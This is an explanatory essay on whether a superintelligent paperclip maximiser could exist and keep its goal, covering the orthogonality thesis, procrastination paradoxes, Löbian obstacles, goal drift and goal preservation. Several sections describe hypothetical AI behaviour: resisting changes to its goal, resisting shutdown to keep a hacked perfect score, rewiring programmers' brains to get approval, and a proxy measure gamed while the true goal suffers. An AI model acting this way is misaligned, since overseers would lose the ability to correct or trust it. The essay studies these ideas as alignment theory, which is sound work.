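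According to Häggström, high intelligence would guarantee moral behaviour only if three disputed views were all true. The first is that objective moral truths exist (moral realism). The second is that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, which he calls moral cognitivism. The third is that knowing them compels the agent to act on them (moral internalism). He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

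Müller and Cannon need something close to all three. They never declare themselves moral realists, but Häggström thinks the view is implicit throughout their paper. He concedes that most of his reply fails if the Tall Order holds. The Tall Order would also undermine his answer to Lindenfors, that an agent which switched to preserving ecosystems never had paperclip maximisation as its goal, because this answer assumes that a superintelligence can have such a goal and keep it.

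Many philosophers hold at least one of these views. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists would hold both. The true share is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

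Internalists also disagree about how strong the link between moral judgement and motivation is. Some say only that a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a paperclip maximiser might be neither. Dung grants the strongest version, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it.

Even then, Dung argues, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would be moral. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give wise advice, but never feel the slightest urge to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that there can be such people, and deny only that her judgements are genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she doesn't fully mean words like "ought". If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist will conclude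 that its judgement was not sincere, which Dung calls "not comforting".

If a superintelligence must by definition make genuine moral judgements, then for a strong internalist it must also by definition have moral motivation. An agent with unlimited skill at prediction and planning might then not count as superintelligent, but it would be just as good at making paperclips.

Genuine moral motivation might also be too weak to matter. Suppose an agent counts each paperclip as 1 and each serious wrong it commits as −1,000. It will refuse to commit a wrong for 900 paperclips but will commit one for 1,100. This agent isn't a pure paperclip maximiser, because it also gives weight to avoiding serious wrongs, but the people around it are not much safer than they would be near a pure one.

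An agent that gave up paperclips to follow an objective morality might still kill us. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on that morality would have strong moral reasons to replace human beings with matter arranged to produce pleasure more efficiently.

### Do people who change their aims show that it could?

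People seem to change their final goals. Totschnig describes someone who spends years on a political cause and then abandons it to devote herself to her family. Müller and Cannon say that a human brought up to count grains of sand or maximise paperclips could think about this goal and revise it. They see no reason why a more intelligent being could not do the same.

The usual reply is that such people never had one fixed final goal. Evolution and upbringing have given us many conflicting drives, and a person changes course when the balance between them shifts. Totschnig accepts that this is probably true in some cases, but he thinks people also change course because they have reached a different view of where value comes from. Häggström suggests that our flexibility may be a symptom of confusion about what we want. He counts the drug addict who robs his mother to buy the next dose among the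 people who come closest to the paperclip maximiser's dedication.

This reply can be too easy to give. Petersen gives the example of Scrooge, the miser in Dickens, who comes to value cheer over money. We could say that Scrooge wanted happiness all along and only found a better means to it, but a goal as vague as happiness would fit almost anything he did. If we can always explain a change of final goal by supposing a deeper goal that stayed the same, no human life could count as a counterexample.

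Dung compares an AI's final goal with our drives for food and oxygen, which nobody revises after reflection. People can act against such a drive for the sake of another goal, as hunger strikers do, though they still get hungry. A paperclip maximiser has no other goal that could give it a reason to act against making paperclips. Dung adds that humans and AI systems are very different, so intelligence and final goals might be independent in one but not in the other.

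Even if some people revise their final goals, this shows only that a general intelligence can do so. A critic of the orthogonality thesis has to show that every sufficiently intelligent agent would give up paperclips. Highly intelligent people don't agree about what to pursue. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong lists famous scientists and mathematicians, including the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and the murderer Ted Kaczynski. He says that such examples only hint that intelligence and goals are independent, and all of these people had human brains, although their shared biology should have made agreement more likely.

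### Could a search for coherence make it considerate?

Petersen tries to show, without relying on objective moral truths, that intelligence leads to ethics. He starts from the difficulty of saying what counts as a paperclip. Programmers can't settle every case in advance, so the agent has to work out the details of its own goal.

At first this looks impossible. To learn what its final goal should be, the agent needs a standard of correctness, and that standard would then seem to be its real final goal. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma". His solution is that the agent can aim for coherence, by adjusting its beliefs and its possible readings of the goal until they fit together, without treating any of them as beyond revision. He thinks this standard is too formal to count as a goal but can still rule things out. For example, the agent can't both require and forbid clips under 20 nanometres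 long, or set out to make clips from a material that it believes doesn't exist. He then argues:

- An agent with a complex goal has to learn what the goal is by making its aims and beliefs cohere.
- To be coherent, it must treat its present and future selves as following one plan.
- For software that can copy and divide itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate descendant.
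- The same connection runs backwards from the agent to its designers, and there is no sharp line between their goals and those of other people.
- So the agent has to make its goal cohere with everyone's goals, which is at least close to ethical reasoning.

Petersen supports the claim about future selves with the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She schedules a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic, knowing that she will want to cancel when the day comes. She might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. He thinks she looks more like two agents in conflict than one agent with odd tastes.

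If the argument works, the maximiser will realise that its designers wanted paperclips they could use, and it will leave people and paper in existence. It will act on this conclusion even if moral internalism is false, because it reached the conclusion by working out what its own goal is.

The step from descendants back to designers is the hardest to accept. Goal preservation gives an agent a reason to want its successors to share its goal, but no similar reason to adopt the goals of whoever made it. Natural selection shaped human beings by favouring those who left more descendants, but people who understand this don't feel obliged to have as many children as they can. Petersen says the designers' goals are at least highly relevant to an agent that is still learning its own. That is true if the agent's goal is to make whatever its designers had in mind, but a definition of "paperclip" that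 ignores usefulness can be just as coherent. Petersen himself mentions an objection by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thinks a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering.

He also makes an exception for a goal so simple that the agent doesn't have to learn it, such as making objects of a given alloy, shape and size. If such a goal could drive a superintelligence, he says, we would "still be in serious trouble". He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He points out that the whole argument is much less likely to be right than any one of its claims. For example, six independent claims that were each 82% likely would have about a 30% chance of all being true.

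### Would a literal-minded agent contradict itself?

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, finds a different kind of incoherence. His main example is a machine that has the task of making people happy and decides to put them all on dopamine drips, whatever they say. He doesn't discuss paperclips, but his argument would also cover a machine that follows an instruction to make paperclips to an absurd extreme:

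- A capable AI will know that its reasoning is fallible, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong and it has to cut its searches short.
- An AI that sticks to its plan when its programmers protest that they meant something else is treating its own conclusions as infallible.
- No coherent intelligence could tolerate this contradiction.
- So an AI of this kind would break down or redesign itself, and would never become the monster in the stories.

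Loosemore expects the machine to turn itself into a system that weighs many weak constraints at once, as he thinks human minds do, and that protects the code for checking what its programmers intended. He predicts in the conference paper that the machine would make itself safe, but in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a forum version of the essay, he says only that it would "probably" be safer.

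Loosemore's argument does not depend on any claim about moral truth or moral motivation. He therefore rejects the charge that he is projecting human values onto machines, and says he is only holding them to ordinary standards of consistency. But a paperclip maximiser can meet those standards. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that its programmers wanted only a few boxes of clips for the office. Its utility function counts paperclips and gives no weight to anyone's intentions, so it can hold this belief about the programmers and keep making paperclips without inconsistency.

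If the agent's goal were to do what its programmers meant, ignoring their protest would be a contradiction, because the protest would be strong evidence that it had made a mistake. A goal that only mentions their approval would not create this contradiction. Yudkowsky has argued that an AI built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first. It wouldn't if consulting them were a fixed requirement, but if it consulted them only to get a "yes", rewiring them might be the surest way to get one.

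Loosemore is right that a machine that never doubted its own conclusions would be badly designed. It would also be bad at making paperclips, so a capable maximiser would have an incentive to correct its reasoning. It might even adopt the flexible design he recommends in order to make more paperclips.

### What follows if such an agent is impossible?

Armstrong defends a restricted version of the orthogonality thesis, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to handle. He argues that if no highly intelligent agent could have the goal of maximising paperclips, then no kind of training or evolution could produce such an agent, and even a society with a million years and huge resources would fail to design one. A rich human society determined to maximise paperclips would also fail to do so, since a society can itself count as an agent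 with a goal. Armstrong thinks this runs counter to everything we know about human nature.

He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of different actions. It is connected to a much less intelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine asks about three plans, and the oracle predicts that they would produce 10,000, 2 million and 40 million paperclips, so the machine carries out the third. Together, the two systems are a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to explain why nobody could build the oracle, or why its predictions would stop being useful when the questions were about paperclips.

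A critic could answer that neither part is an intelligent agent with an arbitrary goal, because the machine with the paperclip goal isn't very intelligent and the oracle has no goal. This reply may save a claim about what counts as general intelligence, but it concedes that a system could pursue paperclips with superhuman skill. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage.

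Armstrong sets moral realism aside because we can't currently settle it by experiment. So he doesn't refute the view that a paperclip maximiser could exist for a while but would then learn the moral truth and change its goal. He points out that builders who wanted it to keep its goal would try to prevent this, and that anyone who holds this view has to expect all such attempts to fail. He says his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents that humans could build, but do not prove it.

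Existing AI systems also provide some evidence. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise its score on a reward function that its designers choose. Dung notes that much the same methods work for many different reward functions. Game-playing systems sometimes learn to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles, and they become very good at this useless activity. Dung leaves open whether an equally wide range of reward functions could produce an agent that can handle complex tasks throughout the real world.

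The philosopher Peter Railton, whose argument Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features may depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, superintelligences would tend to develop moral abilities as they learned, and so might reject an arbitrary goal. Dung replies that having moral abilities does not entail being motivated to use them, and that the orthogonality thesis would hold anyway. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people for moving from the thesis, which is only about what is possible, to the much stronger claim that hostile AI is likely.

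Other positions lie between the orthogonality thesis and the Moral Realism Tall Order. Häggström describes an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but always ends at the one true morality if the Tall Order is true. On an intermediate view, a superintelligence's path could end at only a limited number of goals, which might or might not include maximising paperclips.

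## Can pursuing subgoals prevent the goal from being achieved?

A paperclip maximiser drops a subgoal when pursuing it would no longer lead to more paperclips, and can resume it if circumstances change. For example, an agent building a furnace to melt scrap would stop if it found a warehouse full of ready-made wire, but would resume building if the warehouse burned down.

None of this changes its final goal. But an agent might judge the value of every subgoal correctly and still never make a paperclip.

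### Endless postponement

Suppose the agent's capacity doubles each year while it puts everything into growth. If it stops growing in year n, it turns all it has into 2ⁿ paperclips. With a ten-year deadline, the best plan is to grow until year 10 and then make 1,024 paperclips.

Without the deadline, stopping growth in year 11 yields 2,048 paperclips and stopping in year 12 yields 4,096. Any plan that ends in paperclips can be improved by stopping a year later, so no plan is best. An agent that chooses each year between stopping now and stopping next year will always choose next year. It will grow forever and make no paperclips, which is the worst result by its own standard.

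The agent's score rises without limit the later it stops building factories, but drops to zero if it never stops. This problem arises even though the agent hasn't come to value factories for their own sake. An agent that compares whole plans can see the problem and commit itself to stopping in, say, year 50, but it can't justify choosing year 50 over year 51.

A deadline would solve the problem, but paperclips made after it would not count. The agent would therefore choose 1,024 paperclips in year 10 over more than a billion in year 30.

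The agent could instead discount the future. If a paperclip made in one year counts d times as much as one made the year before, stopping in year n scores (2d)ⁿ. When d is 90%, this is 1.8ⁿ, which grows every year, so the agent still postpones. When d is 40%, it is 0.8ⁿ, which is highest at the start, so the agent makes one paperclip immediately and stops. Discounting gives more sensible answers if growth slows down. When d is 60%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if capacity grows by more than about 67%, so the agent would wait while its capacity was doubling and stop once growth fell to 50% a year. But any choice of d adds something to the original goal.

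An upper limit on utility isn't enough by itself to stop the agent from delaying. With the bounded function U = P / (P + 1,000), stopping in year 20 scores about 0.9990 and stopping in year 21 about 0.9995, so delay is still better. But the gains shrink, and a small risk can outweigh them. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a disaster destroys everything before the agent has made any paperclips. An agent with U = P would still postpone, because each year's delay multiplies its expected total by 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. The agent with the bounded function would stop in year 16 and make 65,536 paperclips. The drawback of bounded utility is that it makes an agent extremely cautious.

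The agent could also settle for any plan that is good enough, such as one that yields at least a million paperclips. Stopping in year 20 would qualify, since it yields 1,048,576. Settling leaves the agent's ranking of outcomes unchanged but changes how it chooses, so it is no longer strictly a maximiser. Stopping in year 400 is also good enough, so the agent needs a further rule, such as taking the earliest acceptable plan.

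Physical limits on growth may also help. After 266 doublings, the agent would have more paperclips than there are atoms in the observable universe (usually estimated at about 10⁸⁰), so growth has to slow long before then. An agent that is certain of such a limit can have a best plan without any change to its goal.

### Leaving the task to a successor

Each delay in the doubling example brings a real gain. But an agent might also put off its task for ever when delay gains nothing, because it trusts a later version of itself to do the task. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* and Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014) examine how this can happen.

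Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. We can suppose that the button starts a factory that makes 1,000 paperclips and then shuts down, so an early start has no advantage. If the agent does nothing, it will be in exactly the same position at the next step. It reasons:

- Suppose I don't press the button now.
- At the next step, I will either press it or have found a good argument that a later version of me will press it anyway.
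- Either way, the button will go down eventually.
- So I don't need to press it now.

The agent does nothing. Every later version reasons in the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

If there were only ten steps, the agent at step 10 would have to press the button itself, and the nine earlier versions would be right to rely on it. With no last step, each version relies on the next, and none of them presses the button.

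The paradox is a useful test of principles of reasoning, although one can fairly object that no real agent has infinitely many chances and that any human would see that somebody has to press the button. An agent that accepts whatever its later versions conclude, merely because they reason as it does, can justify doing nothing for ever.

Some doubt about its successors would give the agent a reason to press the button now. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that none of them will press the button, pressing it now yields 1,000 paperclips and waiting yields an expected 990. But replacing proofs with probabilities isn't enough by itself. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system designed by Paul Christiano and others runs into almost the same paradox.

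### Why can't the agent prove that its successor is reliable?

The agent could require proof that a successor will do well before handing over to it. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve successors very like themselves, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The Löbian obstacle is named after the logician Martin Löb.

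Suppose an agent departs from a safe default only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the alternative is at least as good. It is considering a successor that would follow the same rule with the same axioms. Its attempt to approve the successor goes wrong as follows:

- The successor will depart from the default only when it has a proof that its action is at least as good.
- The agent can't foresee all these proofs and check them one by one. It needs a general principle that whatever the successor proves is true.
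- The successor uses the agent's own axioms, so this principle amounts to "whatever I can prove is true".
- Applied to the false statement 0 = 1, the principle implies that the agent's axioms never lead to a proof of 0 = 1. In other words, they are consistent.
- By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

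The agent can't solve this problem by adding the principle as an extra axiom. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if this statement is provable, it is true" already proves the statement. Fallenstein and Soares point out that, with this axiom, the agent could prove that its successor's default is the worst of all possible policies, whatever that default was.

The successor may still be reliable, and the agent may have excellent evidence that it is. An agent that maximises expected paperclips doesn't need a proof. Suppose it expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it stays as it is, and thinks a successor has a 99.9% chance of making 2,000 and a 0.1% chance of making none. The successor would make an expected 1,998 paperclips, so the agent should build it.

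An agent that expects to rewrite itself many times has more reason to want proof that each rewrite is safe, because small risks accumulate. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% risk of failure, the chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites without a failure is about 37%.

The obstacle can also prevent procrastination. If the default in the button example is to press the button, an agent that can't prove its successor will press it has to do so itself. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that anyone who works around the obstacle must take care not to bring back the procrastination paradox.

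### What later work has achieved

One way around this problem is to give each agent stronger axioms than its successor. An agent at level 7 can prove that whatever a level 6 agent proves is true, a level 6 agent can do the same for level 5, and so on. But the level 7 agent can rewrite itself only seven times, and each version can prove less than the one before.

An endless series of systems, each proving that the next proves only true statements, would remove this limit. But Yudkowsky's note reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if all these systems contain ordinary arithmetic, none of them can correctly describe the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. They fit only number systems that also have infinitely large "numbers". Such a system might prove that the button goes down at some step, although no agent taking the steps one at a time would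 ever reach that step.

Fallenstein found an endless series of systems that avoids this fault. Each system guarantees the next one's conclusions only when they claim that something holds at every time and each time can be checked separately. An example is "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". "Someone will press the button eventually" does not qualify, because no amount of waiting could refute it.

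Discounting makes this result more useful. If everything after a certain date can add only a small, known amount to the score, the agent can compare plans over longer and longer finite stretches of the future. Fallenstein and Soares show how an agent with such a goal could justify an unlimited series of rewrites. However, its goal would no longer be simply to make as many paperclips as possible, since paperclips in the distant future would count for almost nothing.

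Other researchers have restricted the successor or asked for less than full trust. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the successor think but not act, which could mean limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief face the same obstacle, and offers two replacements that avoid it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

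These approaches don't all carry over to a maximiser. *Embedded Agency* (2019) noted that the results at the time applied only to limited kinds of decision procedure, such as those that aim for an acceptable threshold. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility, building on Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. These agents use updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation.

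In the simplest case, an agent chooses all its future responses at once. If its rewards depend only on what it does, and not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it can choose the behaviour that the modification would have produced. We can learn little about trust from this case, because the agent leaves no decisions for later.

Demski and colleagues also prove a result for an agent that chooses its responses one at a time, without knowing what it will choose later. The result needs much stronger assumptions. Each modification can change only one response, and the agent's estimate of how good its later choice will be must be at least as high as if it had already worked out the best one. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

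*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no automatic check that always finishes can accept every successor that is an improvement and reject all others. For any such check, someone could write a successor that runs the check on itself and then acts so that the verdict is wrong. In paperclip terms, this successor makes no paperclips if the check accepts it and 100 if the check rejects it.

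A check can still avoid accepting any bad successor by accepting only those that come with a valid proof, but it will then miss infinitely many good ones. It can also be right every time about how successors perform within a fixed time limit, because a program that has to run the whole check first will run out of time.

### Endless checking

An agent may also fail to stop after it has succeeded, like Bostrom's agent that keeps testing its 32 paperclips. People usually stop checking much sooner because they have other things to do.

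A paperclip maximiser has a similar reason to stop inspecting its paperclips. Suppose it has made 1,000 and expects 10 of them to be faulty. Each inspection uses enough wire for 3 paperclips and lets it repair nine-tenths of the faulty ones. The first inspection repairs 9 paperclips, which is more than the wire could have made. A second would repair only 0.9 on average, so the agent goes back to making paperclips. In this respect, the unlimited goal leads to better behaviour than the modest one.

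A fixed time limit helps because nothing the agent does after the deadline can affect whether it succeeded. An agent that wants to have made a million paperclips by midnight has no reason to check them after that. A goal of doing something "as soon as possible" is less safe. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and argues that acquiring resources first would only delay the milk. He is right about the period before the delivery, but afterwards the agent can't be completely certain that it delivered the milk. Since a late delivery is better than none, it still has a reason to keep checking.

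A target that recurs every year also discourages excessive checking. Suppose another recount would add one in a billion to the chance that this year's paperclips are all there. The equipment for the recount has a one-in-a-million chance of provoking people to shut the agent down, which would make it miss the next ten years' targets. The expected loss is 10,000 times the expected gain. A recurring target gives less protection against an agent so powerful that nobody could shut it down, and it might still lead the agent to stockpile steel for future years.

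### When a measure improves and the goal suffers

Checking too little is also risky. An agent that wants to improve its factory will often rely on a quick measure, and raising the score on that measure becomes a subgoal. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls. To put their example in terms of paperclips, suppose a factory has six machines, each of which makes one paperclip if it works. The agent tests each version of the factory for an hour, but slow machines take longer than that.

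| Version | Fast machines | Slow machines | Broken machines | Paperclips within the hour | Paperclips in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one machine and breaks another. The test result rises steadily from 0 paperclips to 3, while the number the factory will eventually make falls from 6 to 3. A longer test would reveal the loss, and Moser and colleagues recommend running one from time to time. The agent's final goal stays the same throughout, but it is wrong about which factory is better and would go back to version 0 if it discovered its mistake.

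### Subgoals that become final goals

An agent that has come to want a subgoal for its own sake won't give it up when it learns that the subgoal no longer serves the original goal. The psychologist Gordon Allport described such lasting motives in people in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). A man who went to sea to earn a living may later become a rich banker and still long for the sea. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd et al., 2018) considers how artificial agents' goals might change as they learn. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats the change from subgoal to final goal as one form of "goal drift".

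Limited computing power is one possible cause. Working out how many paperclips every action will lead to takes a lot of calculation, so an agent may store some of the answers. Once it has learned that a spool of wire leads to 500 paperclips, it can give each new spool a value of 500 without recalculating. Training could have a similar effect by strengthening whatever the agent does before it succeeds. If all the wire-bending machines then break for good, wire no longer leads to paperclips, but the agent may go on collecting it.

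We can't tell from this behaviour alone whether the agent's final goal has changed. That depends on what the agent would do if it fully understood that the wire was now useless. If it would stop collecting wire, it only had an out-of-date subgoal. If it would carry on, it has added a second final goal, and its utility function has become something like U = P + 500 for each spool. This addition can directly prevent it from making paperclips. For example, it would refuse to use a new machine that could make 400 paperclips from a spool, because it values keeping the spool at 500.

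Some people argue that an agent's present values can give it a reason to add a new one. A learning agent may enter an area where its values offer little guidance. For example, a woman who believes in being kind and not stealing may not know how to choose between charities. She could adopt the principle of doing as much good as possible, but limit it so that it never requires her to steal. The new value helps her make decisions that her old values left open, and she chose it to fit with them.

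The argument works best for agents with several values that each cover part of life. "As many paperclips as possible", once defined precisely enough, already ranks every outcome, so no new value is needed to rank them. The maximiser may still lack the time to work out the ranking. Suppose it loses 5 paperclips per decision by calculating fully, but only 1 on average by following the rule "collect wire", which is sometimes mistaken. It should follow the rule, but it can treat collecting wire as a subgoal and drop the rule when circumstances change. It gains nothing by valuing wire for its own sake, unless other agents would treat it differently for doing so.

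An ideal maximiser wouldn't acquire a new final goal by accident. It values a spool of wire only for the paperclips it expects to make with it, so when the machines break for good, the value falls to zero. If it foresaw that a learning process would leave it with a lasting desire for wire, it would predict fewer paperclips and prevent the change. But an agent with finite computing power has to store some of its conclusions. It can record the reason for each subgoal and check from time to time whether the reason still holds. Checking also uses resources, so by its own standard it should stop when another check would lose more paperclips than it could be expected to save, even if this leaves a small risk that its goal will drift.

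## How does an agent evaluate a future in which its goal has changed?

An ideal maximiser would stop itself from developing a lasting desire for wire, because it would predict that the desire would lead to fewer paperclips. This assumes that it judges the future by its current goal. After the change, though, it would be happy with wire, so we need to explain why that later judgement doesn't count.

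### The argument for goal preservation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument well known. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these is to protect their utility functions. Bostrom's case for goal-content integrity is essentially the same. Applied to the paperclip maximiser, the argument runs as follows:

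- The agent chooses whichever option it expects to lead to the most paperclips.
- Changing its goal is one of its options, so it assesses this option in the same way.
- After the change, it would work towards the new goal and make fewer paperclips.
- It can foresee this.
- So it will not change its goal, and it has a reason to stop anyone else from changing it.

This works even if the agent isn't attached to its goal, as long as it decides before the change takes effect, while the number of paperclips is still all it cares about.

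In Yudkowsky's illustration, Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered, is offered a pill that will make him want to kill people. As *Preference stability* explains, Gandhi refuses the pill because he expects that if he took it, he would commit murders, which he regards as bad. He may know that his later self would be glad to have taken it, but that approval is part of what he wants to avoid.

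The argument also covers additions to a goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible. The robot would resist any attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

The agent would not resist every change to itself. A faster search algorithm would help it win more games for as long as it exists. Omohundro says in a conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that an agent will therefore want to improve itself, but very carefully, because a rewrite that subtly altered its goal would also affect its whole future. Its later versions will rewrite themselves too, so it has a reason to state its goal explicitly to help them preserve it. He thinks that giving an agent an aversion to changing its own code wouldn't prevent self-improvement, because the agent could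 build another machine to run the improved code.

The step about foresight is the most likely to fail in practice. *Preference stability* points out that a less advanced agent may not understand what a given change to its code will do. It might want to improve itself without altering its goal but not know how. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and suggests that this may be because they don't know precisely what those goals are.

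Even an agent with perfect foresight would sometimes accept a change to its goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, describes an agent with two buttons, whose only goal is to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing the left button gives it the goal of pressing the right one instead, and pressing the right button restores its original goal. Over ten turns, an agent that accepts these changes presses the left button five times, while an agent determined to keep its goal can never press it. Judging options by its current goal usually gives an agent reason to keep that goal, but here it gives the agent reason to change it.

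So we can use the argument to predict what an agent will do if it judges its options in this way. The argument doesn't show that an agent that simply dropped its goal would be irrational, and some philosophers deny that dropping a goal this way would break any rule of means-rationality.

### Two rules for scoring the future

An agent could use either of two rules to score a future in which its goal might change:

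- Evaluation by the present goal: maximise E[Σ V₀(sₜ)]
- Evaluation by the later goal: maximise E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- t is the number of a day in the future, and 0 is the moment of decision.
- sₜ is the state of the world on day t, including whatever the agent makes that day.
- V₀ is the goal the agent has now, written as a rule that gives each day a score. For the maximiser, the score is the number of paperclips it makes that day.
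- Vₜ is the goal the agent will have on day t, written in the same way.
- Σ means that the agent adds up the scores for all the days.
- E means that it averages these totals over all the ways things might turn out, weighted by their probabilities.

The rules differ only in the small number or letter after V, and they always agree if the agent's goal never changes.

Suppose the agent has ten days and can make either 100 paperclips or 300 staples a day. It can keep its goal, switch to valuing staples, or switch to an easy goal that gives each day a million points whatever happens. Any switch takes effect before the first day. An agent with the easy goal has no reason to do anything, so we can assume it makes nothing.

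| Option | Paperclips | Staples | Score by the present goal | Score by the later goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Switch to staples | 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Switch to the easy goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000,000 |

A paperclip maximiser will keep its goal if it judges possible futures by the goal it has now. If it instead judges each future by the goal it would have then, it would rather switch to making staples than keep making paperclips, and it would prefer a goal that is easy to satisfy over both.

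The later-goal rule also depends on an arbitrary choice of units, because it compares scores from different goals. An agent whose only goal is to make staples would act the same whether it scored each staple as one point or a tenth of a point. But at a tenth of a point, switching to staples would score 300 instead of 3,000, so an agent following the later-goal rule would prefer to keep its paperclip goal.

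The same problem arises for any theory that aims to satisfy people's preferences. *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* quotes someone who asked on a utilitarian forum in 2007 whether it would be much easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe. An AI that had to satisfy the preferences of whoever exists might kill everyone and create new people who are easier to please, or persuade us to like the world as it is. Philosophers have defended subtler ways of giving weight to later preferences, but the simple rule above doesn't stop an agent from choosing a goal because it is easy.

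### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalise the argument for goal preservation in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step in their model, an agent chooses an action and the utility function or policy it will use at the next step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on everything that has happened so far. They define three kinds of agent that differ in how they evaluate the future.

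| Agent | Which goal scores the future? | Does it predict how a change would affect its own behaviour? | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The later goal | It makes no difference | Seeks change |
| Ignorant | The present goal | No | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present goal | Yes | Avoids harmful change |

The *hedonistic* agent follows the later-goal rule. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy is better for it than adopting a utility function that gives everything the highest possible score. In their model, each step scores between 0 and 1, and each later step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction is 0.9, a score of 1 at every step gives a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the highest total any policy can reach.

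Everitt and colleagues give the example of an intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the program submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic program sends the command and stops trying to win at chess. It might then not care whether anyone switched it off, or it might care only about surviving to keep its perfect score. They find the second case most worrying, since such an agent could be hard to stop.

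The *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present goal but assumes that changing its goal won't change how it acts. In the paperclip example, it expects to make 1,000 paperclips whether or not it switches to staples, so it has no preference. Everitt and colleagues prove that this indifference holds in general, and that such an agent may therefore damage itself by accident. If switching freed enough wire for one more paperclip on the first day, the agent would expect 1,001 paperclips and switch. It would then make none, because by the first day it would want only staples. The error is in its prediction of its own behaviour, not in its original goal or its arithmetic.

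The *realistic* agent judges the future by its present goal and correctly predicts what it would do after each change. If it starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function. The proof works one step at a time. If the agent chose a successor that would act worse in some situation that could arise, its expected score would be lower than if it kept its present policy, because the agent gives every possible observation some probability. An optimal agent therefore wouldn't choose that successor. It could still make harmless changes, such as running the same policy on faster code.

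Bill Hibbard proved an earlier version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He showed that an agent will never change its utility function if it modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues remove the requirement of a strict increase, so an agent that chooses at random between equally good options is still safe. They point out that Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, because an agent that leaves itself alone when the scores are equal never makes the accidental change.

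### What the theorem assumes

The realistic agent has to start with an optimal policy and know exactly how each change would affect it. Few real systems would meet either condition. But Everitt and colleagues generously assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time, because they want to show that it won't misuse this ability. The theorem also covers only the situations the agent actually encounters, so its policy might include terrible instructions for a situation that never arises.

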